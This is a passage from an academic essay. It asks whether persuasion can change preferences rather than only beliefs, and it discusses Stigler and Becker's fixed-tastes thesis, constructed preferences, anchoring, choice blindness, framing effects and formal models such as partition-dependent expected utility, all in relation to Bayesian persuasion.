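The shopper's loss is consistent with the theorem about free information because the advertisement affects her payoffs directly. The advertisement is an incentive by Kamenica and Gentzkow's definition, since it changes the marginal utility of the shoes. Becker and Murphy keep tastes fixed by treating the message as something people have tastes about, and the Bayesian persuasion model excludes such messages.

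### What the thesis rules out

The first premise is that tastes are the same for everyone and that they last. Bayesian persuasion requires only that the message leave the receiver's utilities unchanged. Receivers can have different utilities, and senders can be unsure what those utilities are. Stigler and Becker do not claim to have explained all differences between people, and say they would welcome an account of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

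Strohmaier and Messerli object to the claim that tastes are stable. Heroin alters the brain, and if preferences are states of the brain, it would be surprising if the drug left them all unchanged. They expect growing up and pregnancy to have similar effects. This counts against the premise as a general truth, though it does not show that a short message can change preferences too. An economist who treats preferences as just a summary of choices would not accept the objection.

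The second premise may be more a change of notation than a discovery. Rosenberg (1985), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, describes Becker's theory as a rearrangement of the usual theory of consumer behaviour, because the usual theory can be derived from it. In the equation for V above, the listener's behaviour can be described as reflecting either a fixed taste for appreciation or a growing taste for concerts. Stigler and Becker acknowledge that they have partly "translated" unstable tastes into household production. They argue that the translation constrains explanations of behaviour, because people should consume less of a commodity when its price rises. But nobody can observe the price of euphoria directly, so an economist who is free to choose the commodity and its production function can fit almost any behaviour.

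Particular versions of the theory do make predictions. A tax on a good should reduce addicts' use by relatively little if the good is harmfully addictive in Stigler and Becker's sense, and by relatively more if it is beneficially addictive. However, Stigler and Becker also suggest using the elasticity of demand to classify addictions. If heroin users cut back sharply when the price rose, an economist could reclassify heroin as beneficially addictive and keep the theory. To test the prediction, researchers would need separate evidence of whether past use reduces the effect of a dose.

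The editor of the *American Economic Review*, which published the paper, had raised a similar concern in a letter of April 1976. The editor thought the advertising section was the most original part of the draft, but wrote that the sections on addiction, habits and fads did not appear to yield refutable hypotheses. Freedman (2016) reproduces the letter in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum: George Stigler through Gary Becker's Eyes*.

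The remaining premise, the fourth, is that the approach is more useful. It is good advice to look for a hidden price before concluding that tastes have changed. Strohmaier and Messerli, who believe that tastes do change, agree that without this approach people might have missed the role of social distinction in fashion. They also point out that models with changing preferences are usually more general than models with fixed ones, so the case for fixed tastes has to rest on simplicity. They quote the philosopher Richard Bradley's reply that the changes in belief needed to keep tastes fixed may be just as ad hoc as the changes in taste they replace. Even if the approach is useful for studying markets over decades, a given message may still have changed its reader's values.

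### Bradley's three models

In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, Bradley (2009) examines how much a theory with fixed tastes can explain. He compares three rules for revising attitudes in a version of decision theory where a person gives each proposition a probability and a desirability. A proposition's desirability is roughly how much the person would welcome learning that it is true.

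| Model | What can change | What stays fixed | What it can explain | What it cannot explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical conditioning | Information | Fundamental beliefs and desires | The judge reads message g and convicts | She half-hears the message and becomes certain of nothing |
| Jeffrey conditioning | Information and prior beliefs | Fundamental desires | She half-hears the message and revises her probability of guilt | She comes to mind wrongful acquittals more |
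| Generalised conditioning | Information, prior beliefs and fundamental desires | Her preferences conditional on each member of some set of alternatives | She comes to mind wrongful acquittals more | She thinks of a possibility that had never occurred to her |

Classical conditioning is the rule in Bayesian persuasion. The second rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, allows for uncertain evidence. To apply it, the person divides the possibilities into exclusive alternatives Aᵢ and revises their probabilities. The new probability of any proposition X is then:

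new P(X) = the sum of P(X given Aᵢ) × new P(Aᵢ)

In the prosecutor's example, the probability of guilt is 0.5 after report g and 0 after report i. If the judge half-hears the report and thinks there is a 0.8 chance that it was g, the probability she assigns to guilt becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4, and she acquits.

Jeffrey's rule takes the new probabilities of the alternatives as given and doesn't require them to average out to the old ones. A theory can therefore hold tastes fixed and explain every change of behaviour by a change in belief, yet still lack Bayes plausibility. Of the three models, only classical conditioning subjects a sender to the limits that Kamenica and Gentzkow derive.

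Generalised conditioning adds changes in desirability. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, derives the rule for a pure change of taste, in which beliefs stay the same:

new v(X) = v(X) + the sum of [new v(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × P(Aᵢ given X)

Suppose that after a sermon, a listener values the relief of a hungry family 5 units more than before. He thinks the chance of relief is 0.6 if he gives and 0.1 if he does not. The desirability of giving rises by 3 and that of not giving by 0.5, so giving gains 2.5 relative to not giving, though his probabilities have not changed.

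This model can explain what the other two cannot, but it has the same weakness as Stigler and Becker's thesis. Grüne-Yanoff reports Bradley's result that any change in beliefs and desires fits the rule for some choice of alternatives, so the model makes predictions only if the theorist specifies in advance which alternatives the message affects.

Even then, the model may not determine what follows from a change in preference. Grüne-Yanoff imagines a diner who prefers Afghan to Bangladeshi food and Bangladeshi to Chinese, and then comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. Her old ranking has to change, but the rule does not determine whether Bangladeshi food now comes first, second or last. He recommends adding a requirement that people change their preferences no more than necessary. Bradley's earlier paper, *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007), treats such revisions as a matter of judgement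 and making up one's mind rather than the mechanical result of fixed desires and new information.

### Writing taste into the state

The strongest defence of fixed tastes treats the receiver's own taste as part of the state, as in the test-drive example, and does not need shadow prices. Her utility becomes u(a, ω, τ), where τ is her taste, and this function never changes. On this view, a man who starts giving to charity after a sermon always valued giving highly in the states where he is a caring person, and he learned from the sermon that he is in one of them. No single change in anyone's choices can refute this description.

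Strohmaier and Messerli, drawing on Dietrich and List, object that the argument requires people to have beliefs about an implausibly large range of possibilities. A more precise objection is that if a message only reveals taste, Bayes plausibility applies to taste as it does to guilt, so no sender can shift a receiver's expected taste in a direction the receiver could foresee.

Suppose a man thinks there is a 0.3 chance that he would love having a dog. A dog is worth 10 to him if he would and 0 if he would not, and keeping one costs him 5. Its expected value is 3, less than the cost, so he does not want one. A breeder then invites him to hold a puppy. If holding it affects him only through what he learns about his taste, he will take it home only when his probability of loving it reaches 0.5. The chance of that is at most 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, the same ceiling the prosecutor faces.

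Now suppose he knows that nine out of ten people with exactly his doubts take the puppy home. Learning cannot explain this, because his posterior would average at least 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is more than his prior of 0.3. He might even refuse to hold the puppy because he knows he would end up wanting it. If holding it only gave him information and had no drawbacks, he would have no reason to refuse.

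A defender of fixed tastes could say that the man was wrong about himself and that his prior should have been at least 0.45. That would explain the change only if he had not foreseen it. The defender could also say that the man expects to reason badly with a puppy in his arms. In that case his tastes are fixed, but Bayes plausibility fails.

The last option is to include a separate taste for each day in the state. He does not want a dog today and foresees that he will want one tomorrow. But tomorrow's taste depends on whether he holds the puppy. In Bayesian persuasion, chance determines the state and the sender can only reveal it. Here the breeder would help determine it, much as the music teacher builds her student's skill. The function u would stay the same on both days, but Bayes plausibility does not limit how far a sender can change the taste that goes into it.

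## Whether people have fixed preferences to begin with

Stigler and Becker hold that tastes do not change, and their critics disagree, but both sides assume that a person has some ranking of her options at any given moment. Many psychologists doubt this, at least for difficult or unfamiliar choices. If they are right, a receiver may have no preference before she gets a message, and the message could then determine what she does without changing her beliefs or any existing preference.

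### The constructed-preference thesis

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering or choosing, rather than retrieves from a stored ranking. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, applies the idea to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as gambles, jobs, homes and surgical treatments. He argues that people form these preferences by methods that depend on the task, instead of reading them off a "master list". They might pick whatever is best on the most important attribute, ignore what the options have in common, or start from a prominent number and adjust it. Slovic takes the idea of an "adaptive decision maker" from the psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson. A later book of the same title, edited by Lichtenstein and Slovic, describes preferences as "often" constructed, so the thesis allows that someone who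 has taken her coffee black for twenty years already knows what she wants.

Two weaker claims resemble this thesis. One is that people have fixed preferences but make random errors in expressing them. In that case, two ways of asking the same question should favour the same option overall. The other is that people have fixed tastes but do not yet know what they are, like the author who had never tried celeriac. With enough experience, they should then reach the same answer wherever they start. But if preferences are constructed, the answer depends systematically on how someone asks the question, and there may be no earlier preference for it to match.

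### Choosing one gamble and putting a higher price on the other

Rational choice theory assumes invariance, which has two parts. Description invariance fails in the well-known disease problem, where people choose differently when they read about lives lost instead of lives saved. Procedure invariance requires that different ways of eliciting a preference, such as asking for a choice or asking for a price, give the same ranking. Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested it with pairs of gambles, including this one, which they offered on the floor of a Las Vegas casino:

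| | Chips won | Probability of winning | Chips lost | Probability of losing | Expected value in chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 12 | 11/12 | 24 | 1/12 | 9 |
| $ bet | 79 | 2/12 | 5 | 10/12 | 9 |

Each chip was worth 25 cents. Participants first chose between the bets and later gave the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88 percent put a higher price on the $ bet. Even among those who had chosen the P bet, 87 percent priced the $ bet higher.

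This inconsistency can cost people money. Suppose a woman prefers the P bet but values it at 9 chips and the $ bet at 15. An experimenter can sell her the $ bet for 15 chips, swap it for the P bet, and buy the P bet back for 9. She has lost 6 chips without playing either bet, and the experimenter can repeat the trades.

The casino results alone do not rule out random error, because people who found the bets equally attractive may have chosen between them at random. Slovic describes a study he did with Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that is harder to explain this way. They offered participants $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. When participants chose between the two, 74 percent took the earlier payment, but when they named the smallest immediate sum they would accept in exchange for each, 75 percent put a higher value on the later one. Random errors around a single ranking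 would not produce opposite majorities.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the findings. They listed thirteen possible objections, including that the experimenters were psychologists, and designed their own experiments to address them, but the reversals persisted. Later economists raised the stakes and still found reversals, though Slovic reports that two teams eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

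To find the cause of the reversals, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman added a sure sum of money that lay between the prices a participant had given for the two bets. If she priced the $ bet above that sum but then chose the sum over the bet, she had overpriced the bet. Circular preferences accounted for 10 percent of the reversals. The other 90 percent violated procedure invariance, mostly because participants overpriced the $ bet. They probably did so because prices and prizes are both in money, which leads people to give more weight to the size of the prize when they set a price. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners, reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent.

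The discrepancy can be much larger. In a problem about highway safety, 67 percent of respondents chose the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4 percent of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

In all these studies, the experimenters stated the odds and amounts, so a change in beliefs about them is unlikely to explain the results. Instead, how much weight people gave each attribute when deciding changed. A seller could therefore change which product a customer favours by asking "How much is this worth to you?" instead of "Which would you like?", without telling her anything about either product. This would violate belief sufficiency.

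### Coherent arbitrariness

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested whether people know how much even simple things are worth to them. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay for it. Some of these decisions could lead to real purchases, under rules that made honest answers the best choice.

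The social security number served as an anchor, a number that people consider before giving their own. Students with numbers above the median were willing to pay between 57 and 107 percent more than the others, depending on the product. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest. But over 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball. The effect is called coherent arbitrariness because the students' prices were arbitrary in level but consistent in order.

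These students might have been unsure what the products were like. To remove that doubt, Ariely and colleagues let 132 people hear an unpleasant high-pitched sound and then asked how much they would need to be paid to hear it again. Before naming a price, some participants had considered a hypothetical offer of 10 cents and others an offer of 50 cents. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average, and the 50-cent group asked for 60. Over nine rounds, both groups asked for more money to hear longer sounds, but their prices did not converge.

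The first price people considered still affected their bids when they traded in an auction, where the lowest bidders were paid to listen to a sound. People who had first considered $1 bid far more than those who had first considered 10 cents. Bids moved closer together within each trading group, but groups that had started with different prices remained apart. Markets can therefore make people agree on a price without making it less arbitrary.

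The order of the anchors also mattered. Another 44 participants heard three different sounds and considered offers of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in either rising or falling order. By the third sound, everyone had seen the same three numbers, but those who had started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, while those who had started with 90 cents asked for 63. A Bayesian who treated the offers as information would reach the same valuation whatever their order. Ariely and colleagues conclude that people treat their first decision as a precedent and try to be consistent with it.

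The anchors seem to have changed only a narrow set of comparisons. They made no detectable difference when participants ranked the sound against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test. They changed how much money participants wanted for hearing the sound, but apparently not how bad participants thought it was. Anchors also had an effect when no money was involved, in an experiment where participants chose between a sound and a drink of vinegar mixed with Gatorade. Those who had first considered one minute of the sound would put up with 82 seconds of it to avoid the drink, compared with 162 seconds for those who had considered three minutes.

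### Do the anchoring results replicate?

Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) compares the original study of what people will pay for products with two later ones. A Swedish study found an effect for five of six products, while an American study by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found no effect for any of its six. Another team failed to replicate an experiment with unpleasant sounds, and field experiments with real payments have found weak effects or none.

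The American study that found no anchoring effect used a random number generator to set its anchors and took place in a laboratory instead of a classroom. Yoon and colleagues varied both features in new experiments with 392 participants. They found clear anchoring effects, near the middle of the range of earlier results, but neither feature explained why the earlier studies disagreed. Anchors had more influence when they fell within the range of prices participants were already inclined to pay.

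*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger meta-analysis by Dan Schley and Evan Weingarten, covers 2,601 results on many kinds of judgment. On average, answers given after high and low anchors differed by about 0.8 standard deviations, and the effect remained large after correction for publication bias. But it appeared to be smaller, or absent, when the anchor was a random number or when participants had incentives to answer well. Both conditions held in the social security experiment, so its threefold difference in price is probably a poor guide to the usual effect of an irrelevant number. Preference reversals are stronger evidence for constructed preferences because they persisted despite sceptics' determined attempts to remove them.

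### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011) point out in *Preference Change Through Choice* that an arbitrary anchor can keep influencing people through a longer series of decisions and produce stable patterns of choice. In Johansson and Hall's experiments on choice blindness, people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another.

The original experiment, published in 2005, had 120 people look at pairs of photographs and choose the more attractive face. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by mentioning a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

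In a 2018 paper, Thomas Strandberg, Hall, Johansson and others asked 140 people for their views on political issues and secretly altered some of the answers to indicate the opposite position. Participants corrected only about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their attitudes had moved towards the false answers, and a second experiment with 232 people gave the same result. The change was considerably larger among those the experimenters had asked to give arguments for the altered answers.

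Part of this may be a change of belief. Someone unsure what she thinks about a tax can reasonably treat her earlier answer as evidence, and here the evidence was false. Bayesian persuasion excludes such deception, so these studies do not show that an honest message would have the same effect. But both groups saw false answers, so a false belief about the past does not obviously explain why giving arguments made the change larger. The participants seem to have persuaded themselves with reasons they came up with on the spot.

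### Query theory

Query theory is an account of how people assemble a preference from memory. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed it in 2007 to explain why people who own a mug typically ask at least twice as much for it as others require to take cash instead of a mug. It has four steps:

1. A person who has to value something breaks the problem into separate questions, or queries, such as "Why would I want to keep this?" and "Why would I rather have the money?"
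2. She answers them one at a time, by searching her memory for reasons.
3. The situation determines which query comes first. Owners tend to begin with reasons to keep the mug, and people who do not own it with reasons to take the money.
4. Recalling one set of reasons makes it harder to recall the other, so the first query produces more reasons and has more influence on the final value.

Suppose a woman knows three good reasons to want a mug and three to prefer the money. Her first query retrieves all three reasons on its side, and her second only one. If she starts from a value of $5 and each reason is worth $1, she will value the mug at 5 + 3 − 1 = $7 when she begins with its attractions and at 5 − 3 + 1 = $3 when she begins with those of the money. (These numbers are invented.)

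Johnson and his co-authors asked participants to list their thoughts as they decided. Owners and non-owners recalled different considerations, and these predicted their prices. Changing the order of the queries could eliminate the price gap between the two groups or create a similar gap among people who owned nothing.

A salesman who begins by asking a customer "What would you miss if you gave it back?" may therefore raise her valuation using only reasons she already had, without making any fact about the product more probable to her. Among beliefs, awareness, decision weights and utilities, the question mainly changes her decision weights, because reasons she fails to recall cannot count in her decision.

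### Discovered and inherent preferences

Plott, who had failed to make preference reversals disappear, offered a different account of them in a 1996 essay. His discovered preference hypothesis holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice to act on them. Their choices are impulsive and partly random at first, but come to reflect what they want with repetition, feedback and real incentives. Eventually, people also take into account that others are choosing rationally.

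This account fits the experiments in which market discipline eliminated preference reversals. It also fits a 2005 study in which Plott and Kathryn Zeiler trained participants in the pricing procedure and let them practice. Owners then no longer asked more for mugs than buyers would pay. But Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden later used much the same procedure and found that owners still asked more for lottery tickets than buyers would pay.

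Consistency after practice is weak evidence that people have discovered preferences they already had, because someone who loses money whenever her answers conflict has a reason to make them agree, whatever she wants. A better test would start groups with different questions or anchors and compare their values after practice. The groups should converge on the same values if people are discovering existing preferences, but each group should become consistent around its own starting point if people are constructing preferences and then sticking to them. The auctions for unpleasant sounds followed the second pattern, though related results have failed to replicate, which makes that evidence less secure.

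The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson argued in 2008 that researchers had overstated the importance of constructed preferences, a subject on which he had published influential work himself. In his view, people also have inherent preferences, dispositions that exist before any choice and may lie dormant until a person encounters a product that suits them. A person may have no opinion about a "medium" pillow in a catalogue but find, after a few nights, that she likes sleeping on it. Experiments on construction tend to use finely balanced options, so they can show that context matters without showing that it matters more than people's dispositions.

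Ariely and colleagues' own results lend Simonson some support, since nearly everyone preferred the keyboard to the trackball whatever their social security number. A twin study by Simonson and Aner Sela also supports him, because it found signs of genetic influence on people's liking for particular things, such as chocolate and jazz. His case would be stronger if evidence showed that people settle on the same liking for a product after long use, however a seller first presented it, and weaker if the first presentation still affected their enjoyment years later. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* that people sometimes cannot tell whether an experience is good or bad even after a brief sample of it, but this doesn't show whether they could tell after long use.

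Each of the three accounts may be right about different choices. Simonson's is most plausible for things that people can experience directly, and Plott's for decisions they make often and with clear feedback. People choose a career or a cancer treatment only a few times, so they have little chance to discover their preferences through practice.

### A receiver with several utility functions

Someone who has not ranked two options has incomplete preferences, which is different from being indifferent. If one of two jobs came with an extra $10, a woman who was indifferent between them would take it, but a woman who could not compare them might remain just as undecided. Slovic quotes the psychologist David Krantz's suggestion that people's rankings may be only partial because their many goals have no common measure.

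Incompleteness is a natural way to model a preference that a person has not yet constructed, although the experiments do not prove that preferences are incomplete. She might have one complete ranking when she chooses and another when she sets prices. The mathematics of incomplete preferences is well understood. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that if preferences obey the other standard axioms of expected utility but may be incomplete, a set of utility functions can represent them. The person ranks one option at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. When two functions rank a pair of options in opposite orders, her preferences do not determine which one she will choose.

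Ariely and colleagues similarly suggest that a shopper has a range of acceptable prices. If an ordinary bottle of wine is worth between $5 and $30 to her, she will buy it at $3 and refuse it at $40, but at $25 she could do either. If she buys it at $25, she treats that decision as a precedent and will also pay $25 for a better bottle. This would explain why anchors have more influence when they fall within the range of prices people are already inclined to pay.

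The same model can be applied to persuasion. Suppose a donor can give to the parish fund, give to a national charity or keep her money. She thinks the fund is well run with probability μ, and she has not settled how much she cares about helping people far away. Two utility functions describe her, with u₂ giving more weight to distant people:

| Option | Expected utility by u₁ | Expected utility by u₂ |
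|---|---|---|
| Parish fund | 10μ | 10μ |
| National charity | 6 | 8 |
| Keep the money | 2 | 3 |

Both functions rank the charity above the fund if μ is below 0.6, and the fund above the charity if μ is above 0.8. Between those values the two functions rank them differently, and a message could determine her choice by its wording alone, perhaps by reminding her of her neighbours. No such message can lead her to keep the money, because both functions rank the charity above keeping it.

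Now suppose that μ is 0.5 to begin with and that the sender can combine a signal about the fund with whatever wording he likes. By Bayes plausibility, the probability of reaching a given posterior is at most 0.5 divided by that posterior. The most he can achieve therefore depends on how her utilities behave:

| The donor's utility | Highest probability that she gives to the fund | Highest probability that she keeps the money |
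|---|---|---|
| Fixed at u₂ | 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 | 0 |
| Fixed at u₁ | 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83 | 0 |
| Unsettled between u₁ and u₂ | 0.83 | 0 |
| Free to move anywhere | 1 | 1 |

An unsettled donor is as easy to persuade as one whose utility is fixed at whichever function suits the sender better. The sender needs to reach only the laxer threshold, because his wording can lead the donor to apply that one. By contrast, the prosecutor who did not know the judge's threshold did best by satisfying the stricter one, because he could not change which threshold she had.

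The set of utilities departs less from Bayesian persuasion than a utility that moves freely, provided that the set is fixed before the message arrives and excludes some utilities that would suit the sender. The concave closure then still gives the sender's maximum payoff, once the value function assumes that every choice the set leaves open is made as the sender prefers. This advantage over a freely moving utility shrinks as the set grows, and disappears if the set includes a utility function for every choice the sender might want. It also disappears if a message can add functions to the set, for example by making the donor care about something that neither u₁ nor u₂ values.

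The donor can lose even in the mild case. The sender's signal that reaches the 0.83 limit leaves her with a posterior of 0.6 five times out of six and of 0 the rest of the time. Under u₁, her expected utility is 6, the same as without the signal. Under u₂, she would have had 8 from the charity without the signal, and now expects 5/6 × 6 + 1/6 × 8, or about 6.3. The guarantee that free information cannot hurt her in expectation, which holds under u₁, therefore fails under u₂.

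## Equivalent descriptions that lead to different choices

A donor who has not settled her values may support whichever charity a message's wording favours. Psychologists have studied a stricter case using frames, which are features of a choice's presentation that can change what people choose without changing the options or the facts. In equivalence framing, the frames are logically equivalent descriptions of the same options, such as a survival rate and the matching death rate.

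Description invariance is the principle that equivalent descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choice. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, observe that theorists usually build this principle into how they characterise options instead of stating it as an axiom. The receiver's utility function u(a, ω), for example, depends only on the action a and the state ω, so an outcome has the same utility however it is described.

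Bayesian persuasion inherits this assumption. But a reader who responds differently to two equivalent descriptions violates belief sufficiency only if both descriptions leave her with the same posterior. Much of the dispute over framing effects is about whether they do.

### The disease problem

The best-known framing effect comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that experts expected to kill 600 people. Two groups read different descriptions of the same pair of programmes:

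| Frame | Sure programme | Gamble | Chose the sure programme | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 chance that no people will be saved | 72% | 28% |
| Lives lost (155 people) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 people will die | 22% | 78% |

Saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die, and the two gambles are also equivalent. Someone whose utility depends on the number of survivors should therefore rank the programmes the same way in both versions. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

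Their explanation is prospect theory, in which people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each further life saved or lost counts for less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that saving n lives has a value of √n and losing n lives has a value of −√n:

| Frame | Value of the sure programme | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | √200 = 14.1 | 1/3 × √600 = 8.2 |
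| Lives lost | −√400 = −20 | 2/3 × −√600 = −16.3 |

The full theory also gives losses more weight than gains and replaces probabilities with decision weights. The same value function applies in both rows, but the wording moves the reference point. The outcome in which 200 people live and 400 die is therefore worth 14.1 in one row and −20 in the other. This difference doesn't require people to care more about the victims in one version than in the other.

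Another experiment used real medical statistics. Of 100 lung cancer patients who had surgery, 90 survived the operation and its aftermath, and 34 were alive after five years. All 100 patients survived radiation therapy, but only 22 were alive after five years. When respondents read these figures as survival rates, 18 percent preferred radiation, compared with 44 percent when they read them as death rates. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that cutting the immediate risk of death from 10 percent to zero seems a bigger improvement than raising the survival rate from 90 to 100 percent. Experienced physicians were as susceptible to the effect as patients.

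The size of these effects varies. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reports a rerun of the disease problem in which 71 percent chose the sure programme in the lives-saved version and 55 percent in the lives-lost version. The gap was 16 percentage points, compared with 50 in the original. The two gaps are not directly comparable, because everyone in the rerun read both versions and the results cover only the 53 percent who passed a difficult comprehension question. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that the usual pattern also changes when the problem gives percentages of lives instead of numbers.

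### Choice from a menu and a frame

Economists have responded to such findings by making the frame an explicit part of their models. Salant and Rubinstein (2008) let choice depend on both the menu of options, A, and a frame, f. A function c assigns to each pair (A, f) the option the person picks. The frame might be the order of candidates on a ballot, a retailer's default option, or the number of advertisements for each product. Salant and Rubinstein count something as a frame only if it is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options.

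Imagine an observer who sees what a person chooses but not the frames. For each menu, he records every option that she picks in at least one frame. Salant and Rubinstein ask when this record could come from someone with ordinary preferences. They consider people for whom each frame triggers one ranking of the options, and who then pick the best option by that ranking. Either of two conditions is enough:

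1. If she picks x from menu A in some frame and from menu B in some frame, there is a frame in which she picks x from the two menus combined. Her record then matches transitive but possibly incomplete preferences, under which she may take any option that no other option on the menu beats.
2. If she picks x from menu A in some frame and y from menu B in some frame, and y is also on menu A, there is a frame in which she picks x from the combined menu. This condition is stronger, and her record then matches complete and transitive preferences with ties.

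The donor with two utility functions illustrates the difference. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the parish fund is well run. A gift to the fund is worth 7 to her under both functions, while a gift to the national charity is worth 6 under one and 8 under the other. If each function is triggered by a different frame, she picks the fund under one frame and the charity under the other, but never keeps her money. She meets both conditions, and the observer could take her to be indifferent between the two gifts.

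An improved version of the fund, worth 7.5 by both functions, gives her a third option. She picks the ordinary fund over the charity in one frame, and the charity over the improved fund in the other. The second condition would require a frame in which she picks the ordinary fund from all three, but she always prefers the improved fund to it. She still meets the first condition, so her choices match incomplete preferences, in which the charity ranks neither above nor below either version of the fund.

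Other people meet neither condition. Salant and Rubinstein describe someone who ranks x above y and y above z. He picks the best available option in a good mood and the worst in a bad mood. He therefore picks y over x in a bad mood and y over z in a good one, but he never picks y when all three are available, and no transitive preference could produce this combination of choices.

Even when a preference fits the record, it may not reflect what the person wants. A shopper might notice products in a fixed order, look only at the first few, and buy the one she likes best among them. If the number she looks at varies, the record ranks one product above another only when she likes it more and notices it sooner, so an observer cannot separate her taste from her attention. Salant and Rubinstein therefore doubt that such a ranking measures her well-being, and recommend studying how choices vary with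 the frame.

The framework makes it possible to state exactly how wording affects choice, but it does not predict which wording will have which effect, because without conditions on c it can fit any behaviour. Prospect theory is more specific, since it predicts that people take more risks when the outcomes are losses.

### How a description can change probabilities

People also respond to the way a description divides up the possibilities. In *Framing Contingencies*, Ahn and Ergin (2007) compare two health insurance policies. One has a $500 deductible for surgery. The other has a $500 deductible for laminotomies (a type of back operation) and a $500 deductible for other surgeries. The cover is the same, but a customer might pay more for the second policy because it mentions an operation she had not considered.

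In Ahn and Ergin's model, a description is a partition, which is a list of events that do not overlap and together cover every possibility. Each event E has a weight ν(E). When a person reads a list of events E₁ to Eₙ, her probability for one of them is:

probability of Eᵢ = ν(Eᵢ) ÷ (ν(E₁) + … + ν(Eₙ))

She then maximises expected utility using these probabilities and a utility function that does not depend on the description. Ahn and Ergin call this partition-dependent expected utility. If the weight of every event equals the total weight of its parts, the description makes no difference and the model reduces to the standard one.

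The model can be applied to the judge in the prosecutor's case, who convicts when her probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The weights below are invented:

| Events on the list | Weights | Probability of guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is guilty; he is innocent | 3; 7 | 3/10 = 0.3 | Acquit |
| He planned the crime; he acted on impulse; he is innocent | 2.5; 2.5; 7 | 5/12 = 0.42 | Acquit |
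| He planned it for money; he planned it for another reason; he acted on impulse; he is innocent | 2.25; 2.25; 2.5; 7 | 7/14 = 0.5 | Convict |

The judge has learned nothing about the defendant, and she still considers the two kinds of wrong verdict equally bad. But a prosecutor who used the third list could convict every defendant, whereas one facing a fixed prior of 0.3 could convict only 60 percent, even with the best-designed investigation. In this model, framing violates Bayes plausibility and leaves utilities unchanged. A defence lawyer could exploit the same weakness by listing different ways to be innocent. Some models of information design let the sender control the partition in this way.

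Ahn and Ergin's model can also reproduce a famous error by the mathematician Jean d'Alembert, who thought the chance of at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin was 2/3. He listed three cases (heads on the first toss, heads only on the second, and no heads) and treated them as equally likely. The model gives his answer if every event on a list has the same weight. If he had split the first case by the result of the second toss, he would have got the correct answer of 3/4.

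Several experiments suggest that the way possibilities are listed affects how likely people judge them to be. In a 1978 study by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, car mechanics judged how likely it was that a particular part had stopped a car from starting. Their answers depended on whether the list named the part's components. In another study, business students at Duke University estimated salaries for graduates of their own programme and of Harvard Law School. The way the researchers divided the salary ranges affected the estimates for Harvard much more, and the students knew less about Harvard salaries.

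In one experiment, people judged whether Sunday would be the hottest day of the coming week. Their answers depended on whether they thought of the other six days as one event or as separate days. The longer lists in the earlier results may have reminded people of possibilities they had overlooked, but that can't explain this result, because people already knew what the other six days were. Ahn and Ergin suggest that events have more influence when a description makes them salient.

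The model makes one testable prediction about these effects, which is that dividing the rest of the list more finely should not change how likely a person thinks one event is relative to another. But it cannot explain the disease problem, whose two versions list the same chances and differ only in how they describe the results.

### Utility defined on sentences

A more direct way to give words a role is to define utility on sentences. In *Language-based Games* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2013), the theorist first chooses a language, which is a set of sentences about the game. A situation is a set of those sentences that can all be true together and to which no other sentence in the language can be added without contradiction. Each player's utility function assigns a number to every situation, so players can prefer one state of affairs to another only if the language can express the difference.

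Their first example is Bob, who wants his marriage proposal to surprise Alice. His utilities depend on what she believes as well as on what he does:

| | Bob proposes | Bob does not propose |
|---|---|---|
| Alice expects a proposal | 0 | 1 |
| Alice does not expect a proposal | 1 | 0 |

A language with only sentences about Bob's actions could not express this preference. Adding sentences of the form "Alice believes that Bob will propose" lets the language express it. If a friend tells Alice about the plan, Bob's utility function stays the same, but he would rather wait because the situation has changed.

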